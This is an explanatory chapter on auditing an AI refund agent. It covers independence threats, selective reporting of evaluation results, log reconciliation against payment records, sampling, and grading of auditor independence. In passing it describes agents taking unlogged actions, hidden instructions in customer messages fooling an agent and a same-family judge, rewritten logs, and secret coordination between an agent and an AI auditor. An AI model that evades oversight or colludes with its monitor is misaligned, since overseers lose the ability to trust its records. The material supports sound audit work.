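Satisfaction scores are harder to compare because the version customers use may affect whether they answer the survey as well as what they think. Randomisation makes the two groups of customers similar, but the customers who answer in each group may still differ.

A sound test can also favour the wrong version. If one version promised 90 days and the other correctly said 30, the retailer would probably find that the false promise raised satisfaction. That finding would be true, but it would be a bad reason to choose the version that promised 90 days.

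### Waiting for later outcomes

A company can partly correct this weakness by linking each conversation to what happened afterwards, such as whether the customer made contact again or complained, or whether staff reversed the agent's decision. By then the customer has often learned something she didn't know when the survey arrived.

A seven-day measure of repeat contact misses nearly everyone affected by fault A, because customers discover the true policy only when they try to return something after day 30. If 200 of the 1,000 customers who received the false promise in September attempt such a return, and half of them complain, the retailer will have 100 complaints about the same promise. An employee who read ten of them would probably find the cause.

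The retailer follows each conversation for 90 days, so it can't complete September's figures until 29 December. Meanwhile, the agent makes another 1,000 false promises every month. The delay also distorts comparisons between versions of the agent, since customers who used the newer version have had less time to complain. The retailer should compare complaints made within the same period after each conversation, such as 60 days, for both versions.

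Reversed decisions are better evidence of error than low scores because an employee has looked at the case again. If 50 of the 500 customers wrongly refused under fault B call the retailer, and staff pay 45 of them, the retailer has 45 probable errors that it can sort by language. The 450 customers who never call leave no later event to find, so dividing the 45 reversals by the month's refusals would greatly underestimate the error rate.

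Later complaints and repeat contacts need checking too, because customers also complain about correct refusals and may get in touch again about a new problem. The company also has to recognise the same customer across chats, phone calls and shop visits. If it stops counting a case as resolved only when the customer returns to the same conversation, it will miss anyone who phones instead.

Waiting helps least with fault C, since the person whose address the agent revealed may never learn where a stranger got it. Accounts staff may discover fault D when they compare the payment provider's statement with the refunds the agent approved, but the customer figures would not prompt them to check.

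## Why the building team's own evaluation is not independent assurance

The retailer could find all four faults in its refund agent by combining its traces, tests, graded conversations and customer figures. Suppose it repairs them and announces that the agent now fails in fewer than 1% of conversations. Customers, regulators and other shops that might buy the agent have to decide whether to rely on that figure. Investors face the same decision about a company's accounts, and the accounting profession has written rules about when outsiders can rely on a conclusion.

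### Three parties and five threats

ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements. It requires three parties. The responsible party answers for what is being examined, the practitioner gathers evidence and expresses a conclusion, and the intended users rely on that conclusion. The responsible party may be one of the users, but it can't be the only one.

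For the refund agent, the retailer is the responsible party, and the users might be its customers or a consumer regulator. If the retailer's own team evaluates the agent and publishes the result, nobody acts as the practitioner. The users receive only the retailer's claim, which a practitioner could then examine.

The practitioner also has to be independent. The ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) lists five threats to independence. The next table shows how they apply to the retailer.

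| Threat | Meaning | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The evaluator gains or loses by the result | The team gets a bonus if the agent launches before Christmas |
| Self-review | The evaluator judges, or relies on, work that they or their colleagues did | The engineer who wrote the policy check also writes its tests |
| Advocacy | The evaluator promotes the thing under examination | The manager who presents the agent to the board also writes the test report |
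| Familiarity | The evaluator is too close to the people involved to question their work | The tester has worked beside the engineers for three years |
| Intimidation | Pressure keeps the evaluator from being objective | A director tells the tester that the launch date won't move |

The code binds accountants, not software engineers, but even an honest team that tests its own agent faces at least the self-review threat. The code also distinguishes independence of mind, the evaluator's actual state of mind, from independence in appearance, which depends on what a reasonable and informed outsider would conclude. A scrupulous engineer may have independence of mind, but a customer cannot verify it.

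The argument against relying on builders applies even when they are honest, because an evaluation depends on many choices that outsiders can't see, and the builder makes nearly all of them.

### Choosing what counts as a failure

If no conversation has more than one fault, the refund agent's original failure rate was 1.62%. A team that counted only incorrect payments would have reported 0.1%, because only fault D sends out money by mistake. A team that counted only wrong statements about the returns policy would have reported 1%. Each figure is correct under its own definition, and a team could advertise any of them as "the failure rate".

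Epic Systems' model for scoring patients' risk of sepsis did worse in an outside test than in the company's own evaluation. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76–0.83. This measure is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, researchers tested the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital and measured 0.63. The model raised an alert for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

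Most of the disagreement was about what the model should predict. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients doctors have already begun to treat. The researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

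Later studies are more favorable to the developer in some respects. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three outside studies of the sepsis model and found 0.65, though results varied widely between hospitals. But for Epic's model of unplanned readmissions, outside studies averaged 0.70, close to the 0.73 that Epic had reported.

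Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022 and measured 0.83–0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems and found 0.82–0.92, so Epic's figures roughly held up. They also found that with the alert threshold low enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13–26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. Epic's figures don't show this, and a hospital would need to know it before asking nurses to respond to every alert.

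Even in this outside test, Wong and colleagues followed a recommendation from Epic, the developer, to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet. This excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the hospital.

A sepsis model produces a score and takes no actions, so we can't use these gaps to predict how far off a builder's figures for an agent would be. But they show that a careful developer can publish a correct number that doesn't measure what its customers want to know.

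In 2024, the attorney general of Texas challenged an error rate advertised by Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises patients' records with generative AI. Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* reports that the company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement that the model has made up. According to Healthcare Dive, the attorney general called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its rate, but signed a voluntary agreement that involved no payment. HIPAA Journal reports that the agreement lasts five years, although the attorney general can end it after one year at the company's request.

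No court examined the rate, so the case doesn't establish that it was wrong, but it illustrates how little a hospital could learn from the advertisement. By the 3/n rule for a run of passes, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 randomly chosen outputs with no severe hallucinations to support its claim with 95% confidence. Someone would also have had to decide which hallucinations were severe. Under the agreement, Pieces must either disclose how it defines and calculates such metrics or hire an independent auditor to check them.

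### Choosing which results to publish

Suppose an agent fails in 2% of conversations and its team tests it on 300 random scenarios. On average, six will fail. The chance that three or fewer fail, for a measured rate of 1% or less, is:

Σ C(300, i) × 0.02ⁱ × 0.98³⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to 3 ≈ 0.149

A single test therefore gives a failure rate of half the true rate or less about 15% of the time. If the team runs ten such tests, each with new scenarios, the chance that at least one gives a rate of 1% or less is 1 − (1 − 0.149)¹⁰, or about 80%. On average, the lowest of the ten rates is 0.9%.

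The team could arrive at this result without meaning to mislead anyone. It might reword the agent's instructions after each disappointing test, test again and stop when the rate falls to 1%. Even if the rewording makes no difference, the team has an 80% chance of getting this result within ten attempts, and it will probably believe that the last change worked. Pooling all ten tests would give 3,000 scenarios and an interval of roughly 1.5–2.5%, which excludes 1%, but an outsider who receives only the last report can't do this calculation.

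The same kind of selection has affected a public leaderboard. Visitors to Chatbot Arena see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. The paper identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4.

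The researchers entered the same model twice under different names to measure the effect of chance alone. It scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between the two entries. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. They then entered two versions of a larger model that had looked equally promising in internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. A company that could enter both and withdraw the lower-scoring version would have ranked nine places higher than if it had entered only that version.

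Singh and colleagues didn't have the scores of Meta's private versions, so they couldn't measure how much Meta gained. In their simulations, the expected best score rises with the number of versions, but the paper is inconsistent about how much, giving about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for 20 versions in another. Most of the authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

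Chatbot Arena's voters had no connection with Meta and didn't know whose answers they were judging. The test was therefore largely independent, but the published score could still be biased because Meta chose which result to release. The retailer would create the same problem if it hired five outside testers and published only the most favourable report.

A builder with access to a test can also train its model to do well on that test. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

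### Shared assumptions, launch pressure and control of records

A team's tests often miss its own mistakes because the same wrong information or assumptions shape both the agent and the tests. For example, the outdated policy page behind fault A can cause the same error in the agent, its tests and the model judge. Engineers who assume that one call to the payment tool produces one payment have no reason to look for fault D.

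A separate evaluation team helps less than one might expect if it works from the same document as the building team. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated. A second team at the retailer would likewise be prone to the same errors as the first if both relied on the policy page.

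An internal tester who finds a fault must also persuade management to act on it. Suppose a tester discovers, a week before launch, that the agent refuses valid refunds to second-language customers. The director, who has already announced the date, may sincerely consider a 0.5% error rate acceptable, or keep asking for more evidence until the launch has passed. OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o after some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) states that the effect of an internal evaluation depends on how people communicate it within the company and how much management cares.

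The retailer also controls its traces, which it could rewrite, and decides which ones an outsider may read.

Nobody has measured how much all of this shifts the results of agent evaluations. The best estimate of how a stake in the outcome can affect results comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviewed 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices according to who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% interval 1.17–1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19–1.51). If half of the other studies found that the product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

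The usual signs of poor method didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) lists how the question is framed and how the study is designed among the ways a sponsor can influence the outcome. For example, a company could run a trial well but compare its new drug with a weak alternative.

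Cochrane rates the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Part of the gap may also arise because companies mainly fund trials of products they expect to succeed. The ratio of 1.27 therefore can't be used to correct an agent's failure rate. But the review gives outsiders reason not to judge a builder's report by the quality of its methods alone, because a study with sound methods can still ask a question that favours the product.

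### Who controls the auditor, and what the auditor shares with the agent

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that an auditor's independence comes in degrees, whereas the accountants' codes treat it as all or nothing. Their grades cover who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the agent, and how well the evidence resists tampering.

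| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, instructions, safety filters, tools and hosting |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Some tools, filters or hosting, but a different version of the model |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud provider |
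| 3 | An organisation that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI model, and the auditor gets its data by a separate route |

Shared components can make the auditor miss whatever the agent misses. An instruction hidden in a customer's message that fools the refund agent will probably also fool a model judge from the same family. A company that won't disclose its components can get no higher than grade 1 on this scale.

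The separate data route is important for the refund agent because, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, even a simple rule-based checker inherits a connector's faults if it reads its records through that connector. Even an outside firm with an entirely different model would therefore miss fault D unless it got the payment provider's own statement. A list of software components would not reveal the outdated policy page behind fault A, because that error is in the specification.

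An audit is graded on control, shared components and evidence, and its overall grade is the lowest of the three, because somebody who wants an undeserved good result needs to exploit only one weakness. Suppose the retailer's team evaluates the agent with a judge built on the same rented model as the agent and relies on the retailer's own traces. Its audit gets 0 for control, 0 for shared components and 1 for evidence, so 0 overall. A regulator's auditor would also get 0 overall if it ran the retailer's model on the agent's own account of its work.

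#### What the model implies

Ghanem and Al-Bander use a mathematical model to calculate how often different audits would find and report faults that an agent had missed. They consider an invented invoice-checking agent with four kinds of fault: a hidden instruction that suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice with altered payment details, an operator who rewrites the log, and secret coordination between the agent and an AI auditor.

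One of the audits uses an internal team, a second agent from the same model family and ordinary logs. Its result for the hidden instruction and the duplicate invoice comes from three assumptions:

1. Each agent misses 10% of faults, so the audited agent misses 100 out of 1,000.
2. In 90% of the auditing agent's misses, the cause is something it shares with the audited agent. It therefore misses about 90 of those 100 faults too and catches nearly all of the other ten, or 9.9 on average.
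3. The internal team reports 60% of what its agent catches, which leaves 5.9 of the 100 faults.

The audit finds none of the log rewriting or secret coordination because, by assumption, ordinary logs in the model contain no trace of either. The next table compares this audit with four others.

| Audit | Grades for control, components and evidence | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination | Mean |
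|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| External firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% | 29.2% |
| Internal team, separate components, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% | 55.8% |
| External firm, separate components, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% | 83.7% |
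| Regulator's auditor, separate components, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 46.5% |

The 5.9% and 83.7% figures both follow from numbers that the researchers chose. Nobody has measured what share of an AI auditor's misses comes from components it shares with the agent, or how often an internal team reports what it finds. If that share is 80–95% and the team reports 40–80% of its findings, the 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. Under a less generous assumption about separate components, the external firm's 77.3% falls to 45.8%.

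The model also leaves out any testing the human team does itself, so 5.9% isn't an estimate of what a real internal audit department would find. An auditor could score perfectly by flagging everything, because the model doesn't count false alarms. The model is set up so that operators reviewing their own work report nothing, and it would be circular to cite the resulting zero as evidence that builders' evaluations are worthless.

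#### Are the grades comparable?

Taking the lowest of three grades makes sense only if a 1 for control is about as serious a weakness as a 1 for shared components, and nothing guarantees this. Suppose somebody added a new grade 2 to the control scale for an internal audit department that reports to the board. External firms would move up to 3, and the overall grade of the external audit in the table would rise from 2 to 3 even though the audit had not changed.

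In the model's results, an audit's overall grade is an imperfect guide to how well it finds faults. The internal team with separate components and attested records has a grade of 1, yet it finds at least 51.6% of every kind of fault. An audit with a 2 on all three scales has a higher grade but finds only 45.8% of some kinds. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the worst result for any kind of fault ranges from 0% to 51.6% among grade 1 audits. In their comparison of all pairs of audits with different grades, the higher-graded audit had the better worst result in 70.5% of pairs, the same result in 24.2% and a worse one in 5.4%.

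Averaging the grades would be even less accurate than taking the lowest. Under the model, the average overrates audits in 92.2% of the 64 possible combinations, compared with 26.6% for the lowest grade. Multiplying the grades overrates fewer audits than taking the lowest, but underrates more.

The rule also fits some faults better than others. It assumes an adversary who looks for the weakest point, which is reasonable for log rewriting. But the refund agent's four faults were accidental, and an audit that finds most kinds of accidental fault is valuable even if it cannot detect one kind. It makes sense to publish all three grades, as Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend, so that readers can see which weakness produced the low overall grade.

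### The case for the builder's own evaluation

Builders know where their systems are fragile. The engineer who wrote the refund agent's connector knows that it resends an instruction after five seconds, and is one of the few people likely to wonder what happens if the first instruction also went through. An outsider would have to learn that the connector exists before suspecting it.

The building team also has access that outsiders often lack. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an AI checker that uses whatever evidence it receives to assess whether an agent is fit for use. When the checker couldn't inspect an agent's private settings, it had to list them as impossible to verify from outside. The retailer can open those settings. An outsider with only the chat window would also do worse than the retailer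 on fault D, because it couldn't see the payments.

The building team can also test sooner than an outside firm. If the retailer's supplier replaces the model, the retailer can rerun its whole test suite that night. An outside firm would need a contract, access and time to understand the system, and its report might describe a version that has since been replaced.

In March 2024, NTIA judged internal evaluations to be more mature and robust than independent ones, partly because auditors had no agreed standards. It also reported a concern that companies required to publish their internal assessments might examine themselves less thoroughly so that they had less to disclose.

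Internal evaluators can be partly independent too. A company can use testers from outside the building team, have them report to the board and keep the test scenarios from the engineers. In the table above, an internal team with separate components and good records finds more than an external firm that uses the agent's own model family, although this ranking rests on the same unmeasured assumptions. Outsiders can also have competing interests, as the Cohere researchers did when they criticised a leaderboard they compete on.

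These are good reasons to expect that a builder's figures will often be accurate, perhaps more accurate than an outsider's, but they don't help a customer tell which figures are accurate. Epic's figures were roughly accurate for its second sepsis model but not for its first, and hospitals could find this out only after other people had tested both. NTIA similarly considers self-assessments valuable but unlikely to be sufficient, because companies that evaluate themselves may be more forgiving. An outside practitioner could also gain many of the builder's advantages if the retailer provided its settings, its traces and an afternoon with the engineer who wrote the connector.

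### What a builder's evaluation is good for

A building team needs evaluation mainly to find and fix faults and to decide whether a change is safe to launch. The team uses these results itself, so it is worse off if it fools itself about them. It doesn't need to convince anyone else that version 3.3 of the refund agent is better than version 3.2.

Routine checks inside the company can also catch failures that nobody would otherwise notice. Levy and Berger describe the legal department of a large aerospace company, where an agent built by a non-engineer began handling sensitive work. When someone asked how the department would know if the agent stopped working correctly, no one could answer. Their remedy is a short list of conditions for each agent, for example that its source documents are reachable, its tools return the expected fields and a named person is responsible for it. Software checks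 the list on a schedule and after every change.

Levy and Berger's AI checker gave the expected verdict in all six trial scenarios. But they wrote both the scenarios and the expected verdicts, as they acknowledge, and six cases are too few to show how many faults the checker would miss. They call the method "continuous assurance". In accounting terms, it is monitoring by the responsible party, which is useful to the company but gives outsiders no independent evidence to rely on.

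A builder's evaluation is also usually the starting point for an independent one, as NTIA notes about self-assessments in general. If the retailer has kept its test scenarios, failed runs and earlier results, a practitioner can rerun a sample and spend the remaining time on what the team didn't think to test.

Outsiders can rely on the builder's word most readily when it goes against the builder's interest. If the retailer announced that its agent had given customers' addresses to strangers, a regulator could act without waiting for an auditor to confirm it, because the retailer has no motive to invent such a fault. The regulator would want to know who had checked before accepting a claim that the agent had never done so.

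## How an independent audit of a production agent works

Suppose the retailer announces, before anyone has discovered the refund agent's four faults, that the agent mishandles fewer than 1% of conversations. Another shop that is thinking of buying the agent hires an outside firm to check the figure. The firm will read traces, grade conversations and run tests, much as the retailer does. But it will choose its own criteria and get some of its evidence from companies the retailer doesn't control.

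### Agreeing what to test

The firm can't test the announcement as it stands, because the retailer hasn't defined "mishandles" or given a period. For Zhao, a claim about an agent is auditable only if it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor and the company settle all four before they look at any results, so that neither can later pick the definition that suits it. For the refund agent, they might agree on this:

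| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1% of the agent's conversations in September contained a failure |
| Failures | A statement or refusal that breaks the returns policy; another customer's details in a reply; a payment that differs from the approved refund |
| Policy | The returns terms that the retailer's lawyers approved, in the version in force on 1 September |
| Population | Every conversation with the agent on the retailer's website from 1 to 30 September |
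| Records and writers | Traces (the retailer); chat log (the company that hosts the website); payment statement (the payment provider) |
| Verdict | Supported if the whole 95% interval for the failure rate is below 1%, contradicted if it is all above 1%, otherwise undecided |

Rewriting a claim in this way often narrows it. In Zhao's invented example of a firm whose agent sends emails, "a person approves every external email" becomes a claim about emails with attachments, sent in March, under version 3 of one policy. One approval may also cover a whole batch. Someone who saw only the original claim and the word "audited" would think the auditor had checked much more, so the auditor should publish the rewritten claim with the verdict.

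Under Zhao's rule, one authenticated exception contradicts a claim about every action. The retailer's claim allows some failures, so the auditor needs a rule based on the failure rate and its margin of error.

### Securing access and listing what the agent can do

The contract states which records the auditor may see, how it must protect them and whom it may interview. The auditor should get the payment statement directly from the payment provider, because the retailer could edit a copy before forwarding it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends that the audited company commit not to keep the auditor's private tests or train on them without consent.

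The auditor then makes an inventory of the agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander's *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* proposes a protocol in which this covers the agent's tools, its credentials and what they permit, its memory, and the systems it acts on. The auditor checks the company's list against the login system, the store of passwords and keys, and the settings of the gateway that the agent's requests pass through. An engineer may have added a tool for a test and forgotten it, but its credentials will still be in the store.

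An inventory can reveal a danger before anyone finds a case of harm. In Zhao's example, the agent's settings let it email any address, although its job required it to email only one outside lawyer. The refund agent's order lookup might likewise accept any order number without checking that the order belongs to the customer in the conversation. That would allow fault C, the leak of another customer's address. Finding this gap wouldn't show that a leak had occurred, because settings establish only what an agent could do.

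The auditor also has to know which version of the agent it is examining. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes in instructions, filters, tools or routing that alter a system's behaviour while its model stays the same. If the retailer changed the agent's instructions on 12 September, the month's traces come from two versions. Documentation may not record such changes. Zhao notes that NIST's draft templates for describing AI cover datasets and models but leave whole systems, including their approval steps, to future work.

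### Checking that the records are complete

Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones and has to select from a source that includes the omitted items. For example, an auditor looking for sales that a company left out of its books can start from the shipping documents.

Most agents have no such second source by default. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them, only the harness, the software that drives the agent, wrote the record of the run. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that ordinary logs are not guaranteed to be complete, because each piece of code controls what it writes to them.

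Even careful readers can miss alterations in an agent's log. *Hearsay* tested models from three vendors and a panel of people on records of agents' runs, some of which had been altered. From the record alone, readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs out of ten, but even the best reader noticed only half of the alterations. Zhao reports that in the same work, a hash chain over the harness's own log detected none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28. Researchers made these alterations for a test, so the results don't show how often real logs are wrong.

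Zhao proves a general version of this limit. Two possible versions of September could leave the same records even if the agent followed the policy throughout one and took a single unrecorded forbidden action in the other. An auditor who reads only those records must reach the same verdict for both, and "supported" would be wrong for the version with the forbidden action. The auditor can therefore support the claim only with a record that the forbidden action would have changed.

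For refunds, the payment provider's statement is such a record. Suppose the traces show 40,000 refunds in September and the statement shows 40,100 payments. The auditor reconciles the two records, which means matching them item by item in both directions:

1. It takes each refund in the traces and looks for a payment of the same amount for the same order. All 40,000 have one, so the refunds that the retailer recorded did take place.
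2. It takes each payment on the statement and looks for a refund in the traces that explains it. For 100 payments there is none, so the traces are incomplete.

Each of the 100 payments repeats the order number and amount of a payment made about five seconds earlier. This is fault D, in which the connector sends the payment instruction twice. An auditor who only looked up each traced payment on the statement would have found nothing wrong. Comparing totals could also miss the duplicates, because if 100 other refunds had never reached the customers, the two errors would cancel out and both records would show 40,000 payments.

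An unmatched item can have more than one explanation. In Zhao's case, the firm's mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The auditor should mark that email "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender. If the retailer's staff issued refunds through the agent's account, the auditor would face the same difficulty, although the five-second gap would still point to the connector.

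The auditor checks the conversations in the same way, by comparing the traces with the hosting company's log of chats opened. If that log listed 103,000 chats and the traces covered 100,000, the auditor could say nothing about the other 3,000. Reconciliation also misses errors that don't affect the second record. A false promise about the return window doesn't change any payment, so the auditor has to read conversations to find fault A.

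### Drawing the sample

Reading all 100,000 conversations would take a person at least 1,000 hours, so the auditor reads a random sample of 3,000, which takes 30 to 60 hours. It draws them itself from the full list, so that every conversation could be picked and the retailer can't influence the selection.

| Fault | Cases expected in the sample | Chance of at least one | What the auditor can estimate |
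|---|---|---|---|
| A: promises 90 days | 30 | Almost 100% | 1%, give or take 0.36 points |
| B: refuses valid refunds to second-language customers | 15 | Almost 100% | 0.5%, give or take 0.25 points |
| C: reveals another customer's address | 0.6 | 45% | Very little |
| D: pays twice | 3 | 95% | Nothing, because the traces show one payment |

The margin for fault A is 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 3,000), or 0.36 percentage points. If the sample contains the expected 30 cases, the auditor projects 1,000 cases for the month.

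The chance that the sample contains at least one case of fault C is 1 − 0.9998³⁰⁰⁰, or 45%. Raising this to 95% would require a sample of about 15,000 conversations. The PCAOB advises auditors to examine items individually where they aren't willing to accept the risk of sampling, and leaked addresses are a good candidate for this treatment. If the retailer has kept the messages unredacted, the auditor can run an address-matching rule over every reply from September. This search finds all 20 leaks in far less time than reading 15,000 conversations.

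The PCAOB also allows auditors to stratify, which means dividing a population into similar groups and sampling each one separately. Suppose the auditor reads 1,000 of the 5,000 conversations with second-language customers and 2,000 of the other 95,000. The auditor can then expect to see about 100 cases of fault B instead of 15, and the margin on that fault's overall rate shrinks from 0.25 points to about 0.09. The estimate for fault A becomes slightly less precise, with a margin of about 0.42 points. The auditor also has to weight each group's results by its share of the population. Fault B appears in 3.3% of the stratified sample, but its rate in the population is 0.05 × 10%, or 0.5%.

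Some of the chosen traces may be missing. Under PCAOB's approach, the auditor checks whether the conclusion would change if all the missing items were failures. Suppose the auditor has found 15 failures and can't obtain 40 of the 3,000 traces. The failure rate could then be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, so it may or may not exceed the 1% limit. The auditor would need other evidence about those 40 conversations and would want to know why the traces were missing.

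### Judging the conversations again

The auditor's reviewers decide whether the agent handled each sampled conversation correctly, without seeing the grade from the retailer's model judge. Reviewers can disagree often, as Im's annotators did, so two people should read at least some of the same conversations to let the auditor report the rate of disagreement.

The result also depends on which policy the auditor applies. Suppose the sample contains 30 cases of fault A and 15 of fault B, and the auditor applies the 30-day terms that the retailer's lawyers approved. It then counts 45 failures, or 1.5%. The 20 leaks and 100 double payments found in the full records add 0.12 percentage points. The total is 1.62%, with an interval of about 1.2–2.1%, which contradicts the retailer's claim.

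Now suppose the retailer gives the auditor the same outdated page that the agent reads, which allows 90 days. The auditor is as independent as before, has the same access and does the same calculations, but all 30 false promises now look correct. It counts 15 failures, estimates an overall failure rate of 0.62%, with an interval of about 0.4–0.9%, and reports that the claim is supported.

The PCAOB calls this kind of error nonsampling risk, because a larger sample doesn't reduce it. An auditor who compared all 100,000 conversations with the outdated page would still find no case of fault A. To avoid this error, the auditor has to ask who at the retailer has the authority to change the returns policy and get the current terms from that person. The auditor would then find the cause of fault A by comparing those terms with the page the agent reads, before reading any conversations.

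The auditor can also use software to repeat some of the judgements. A simple program could compare all 40,000 refunds with the order prices. A model judge from a different family than the agent's could grade every conversation, though the auditor would need to measure its error rates, as with any other judge. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to report the share of faults such a system detects and its false alarm rate. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), which studies audits that people and AI agents carry out together, adds that the audit record should preserve what the AI produced, what the auditor accepted or changed, and the versions of both systems.

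### Testing the controls and the live agent

A control is a step that a company takes to prevent or catch errors. The retailer requires a supervisor to approve refunds above £200. To check whether supervisors did so in September, the auditor picks refunds above £200 from the payment statement and looks for the approval of each one. Starting from the list of approvals would miss any refund that lacked one.

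The auditor must also decide what counts as an approval. In Zhao's case, the agent's log for one email showed that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the policy required an approval from the firm's authorization server, which issues permissions. The server's complete log contained no approval for that email, so the email broke the policy. For another email, the server's log had been lost in a move between storage systems, so the verdict was "undecidable" and the lost log was a separate finding. The refund agent's traces have no field for approvals, so unless supervisors record them somewhere else, the auditor can't reach a verdict on this control either.

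The sample can be much smaller than 3,000, because the auditor needs to know only whether the control works well enough to rely on. PCAOB's standard suggests that an auditor who wants to rely heavily on a control, without other tests of it, might tolerate failures in 5% of cases or fewer. By the 3/n rule, if all 60 refunds in a sample have an approval, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 5%. A missing approval means that nobody checked the refund, which may still have been correct.

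Some controls leave no documents to sample. For example, if the retailer forbids engineers from publishing their own changes to the agent, the auditor can ask an engineer to try it and observe whether the attempt succeeds.

The auditor also tests the live agent as a customer would, to confirm that it behaves like the one in the traces. It opens ordinary accounts, buys goods and asks to return them, without telling the retailer which accounts are its own. It can test for leaks safely by using one of its accounts to ask for the address on another. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that the auditor declare which threats it tested and generate the probes with a different system from the agent's, so that the two are less likely to share a blind spot. Anyone who doubts the results should be able to repeat a sample of the tests.

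Probes are particularly useful for establishing causes. The auditor could send 100 pairs of valid refund requests that are identical except that one is in fluent English and the other has a second-language speaker's mistakes. If the agent refuses ten of the second group and none of the first, the wording is almost certainly the reason. But probes don't measure how often a fault occurs in real traffic, because the auditor chooses the requests. They are also a poor way to find rare faults. Fault D affects one refund in 400, so an auditor who returned 20 purchases and checked its bank statement would have only a 5% chance of finding a double payment.

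### Correcting the draft and signing the conclusion

The auditor shows its draft to the retailer before publishing it. Suppose the draft lists 47 failures in the sample, and the retailer points out that two of the customers had bought their coats under a Christmas offer with a 90-day return window. The auditor checks the terms of the offer and removes the two conversations, which leaves 45. If the retailer argued that a wrong statement about the return window shouldn't count as a failure, the auditor would still count it, because both sides had agreed on the definition of a failure beforehand. Brundage and colleagues recommend documenting such responses so readers can see what the company objected to and how the auditor dealt with it.

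Brundage and colleagues want the final report to give the scope and any exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning. For the refund agent, it would state that the failure rate in September was about 1.6%, list the versions of the agent that ran that month, and specify that the audit covered the website but not telephone calls. They also want conclusions to lapse when the conditions behind them no longer hold, for example when the company replaces the model. Ghanem and Al-Bander require the opinion to be signed by a named person who has the authority to withhold it. They allow AI systems to help gather the evidence but not to issue the conclusion.

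The conclusion applies to the policy in the agreed claim. The auditor hasn't determined whether the returns terms comply with consumer law, or who is legally responsible for the 20 leaked addresses.

### Auditing a process, a design or outcomes

An auditor can examine how a company manages its agent, how it has set the agent up, or what the agent did. A company could do well on one of these and badly on another.

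| What the auditor examines | Evidence at the retailer | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Management process | Someone is responsible for the agent; staff run the test suite before each change | The test suite may contain the wrong policy |
| Design | Refunds above £200 need a supervisor; the order lookup checks who is asking | Staff may bypass the controls or switch them off |
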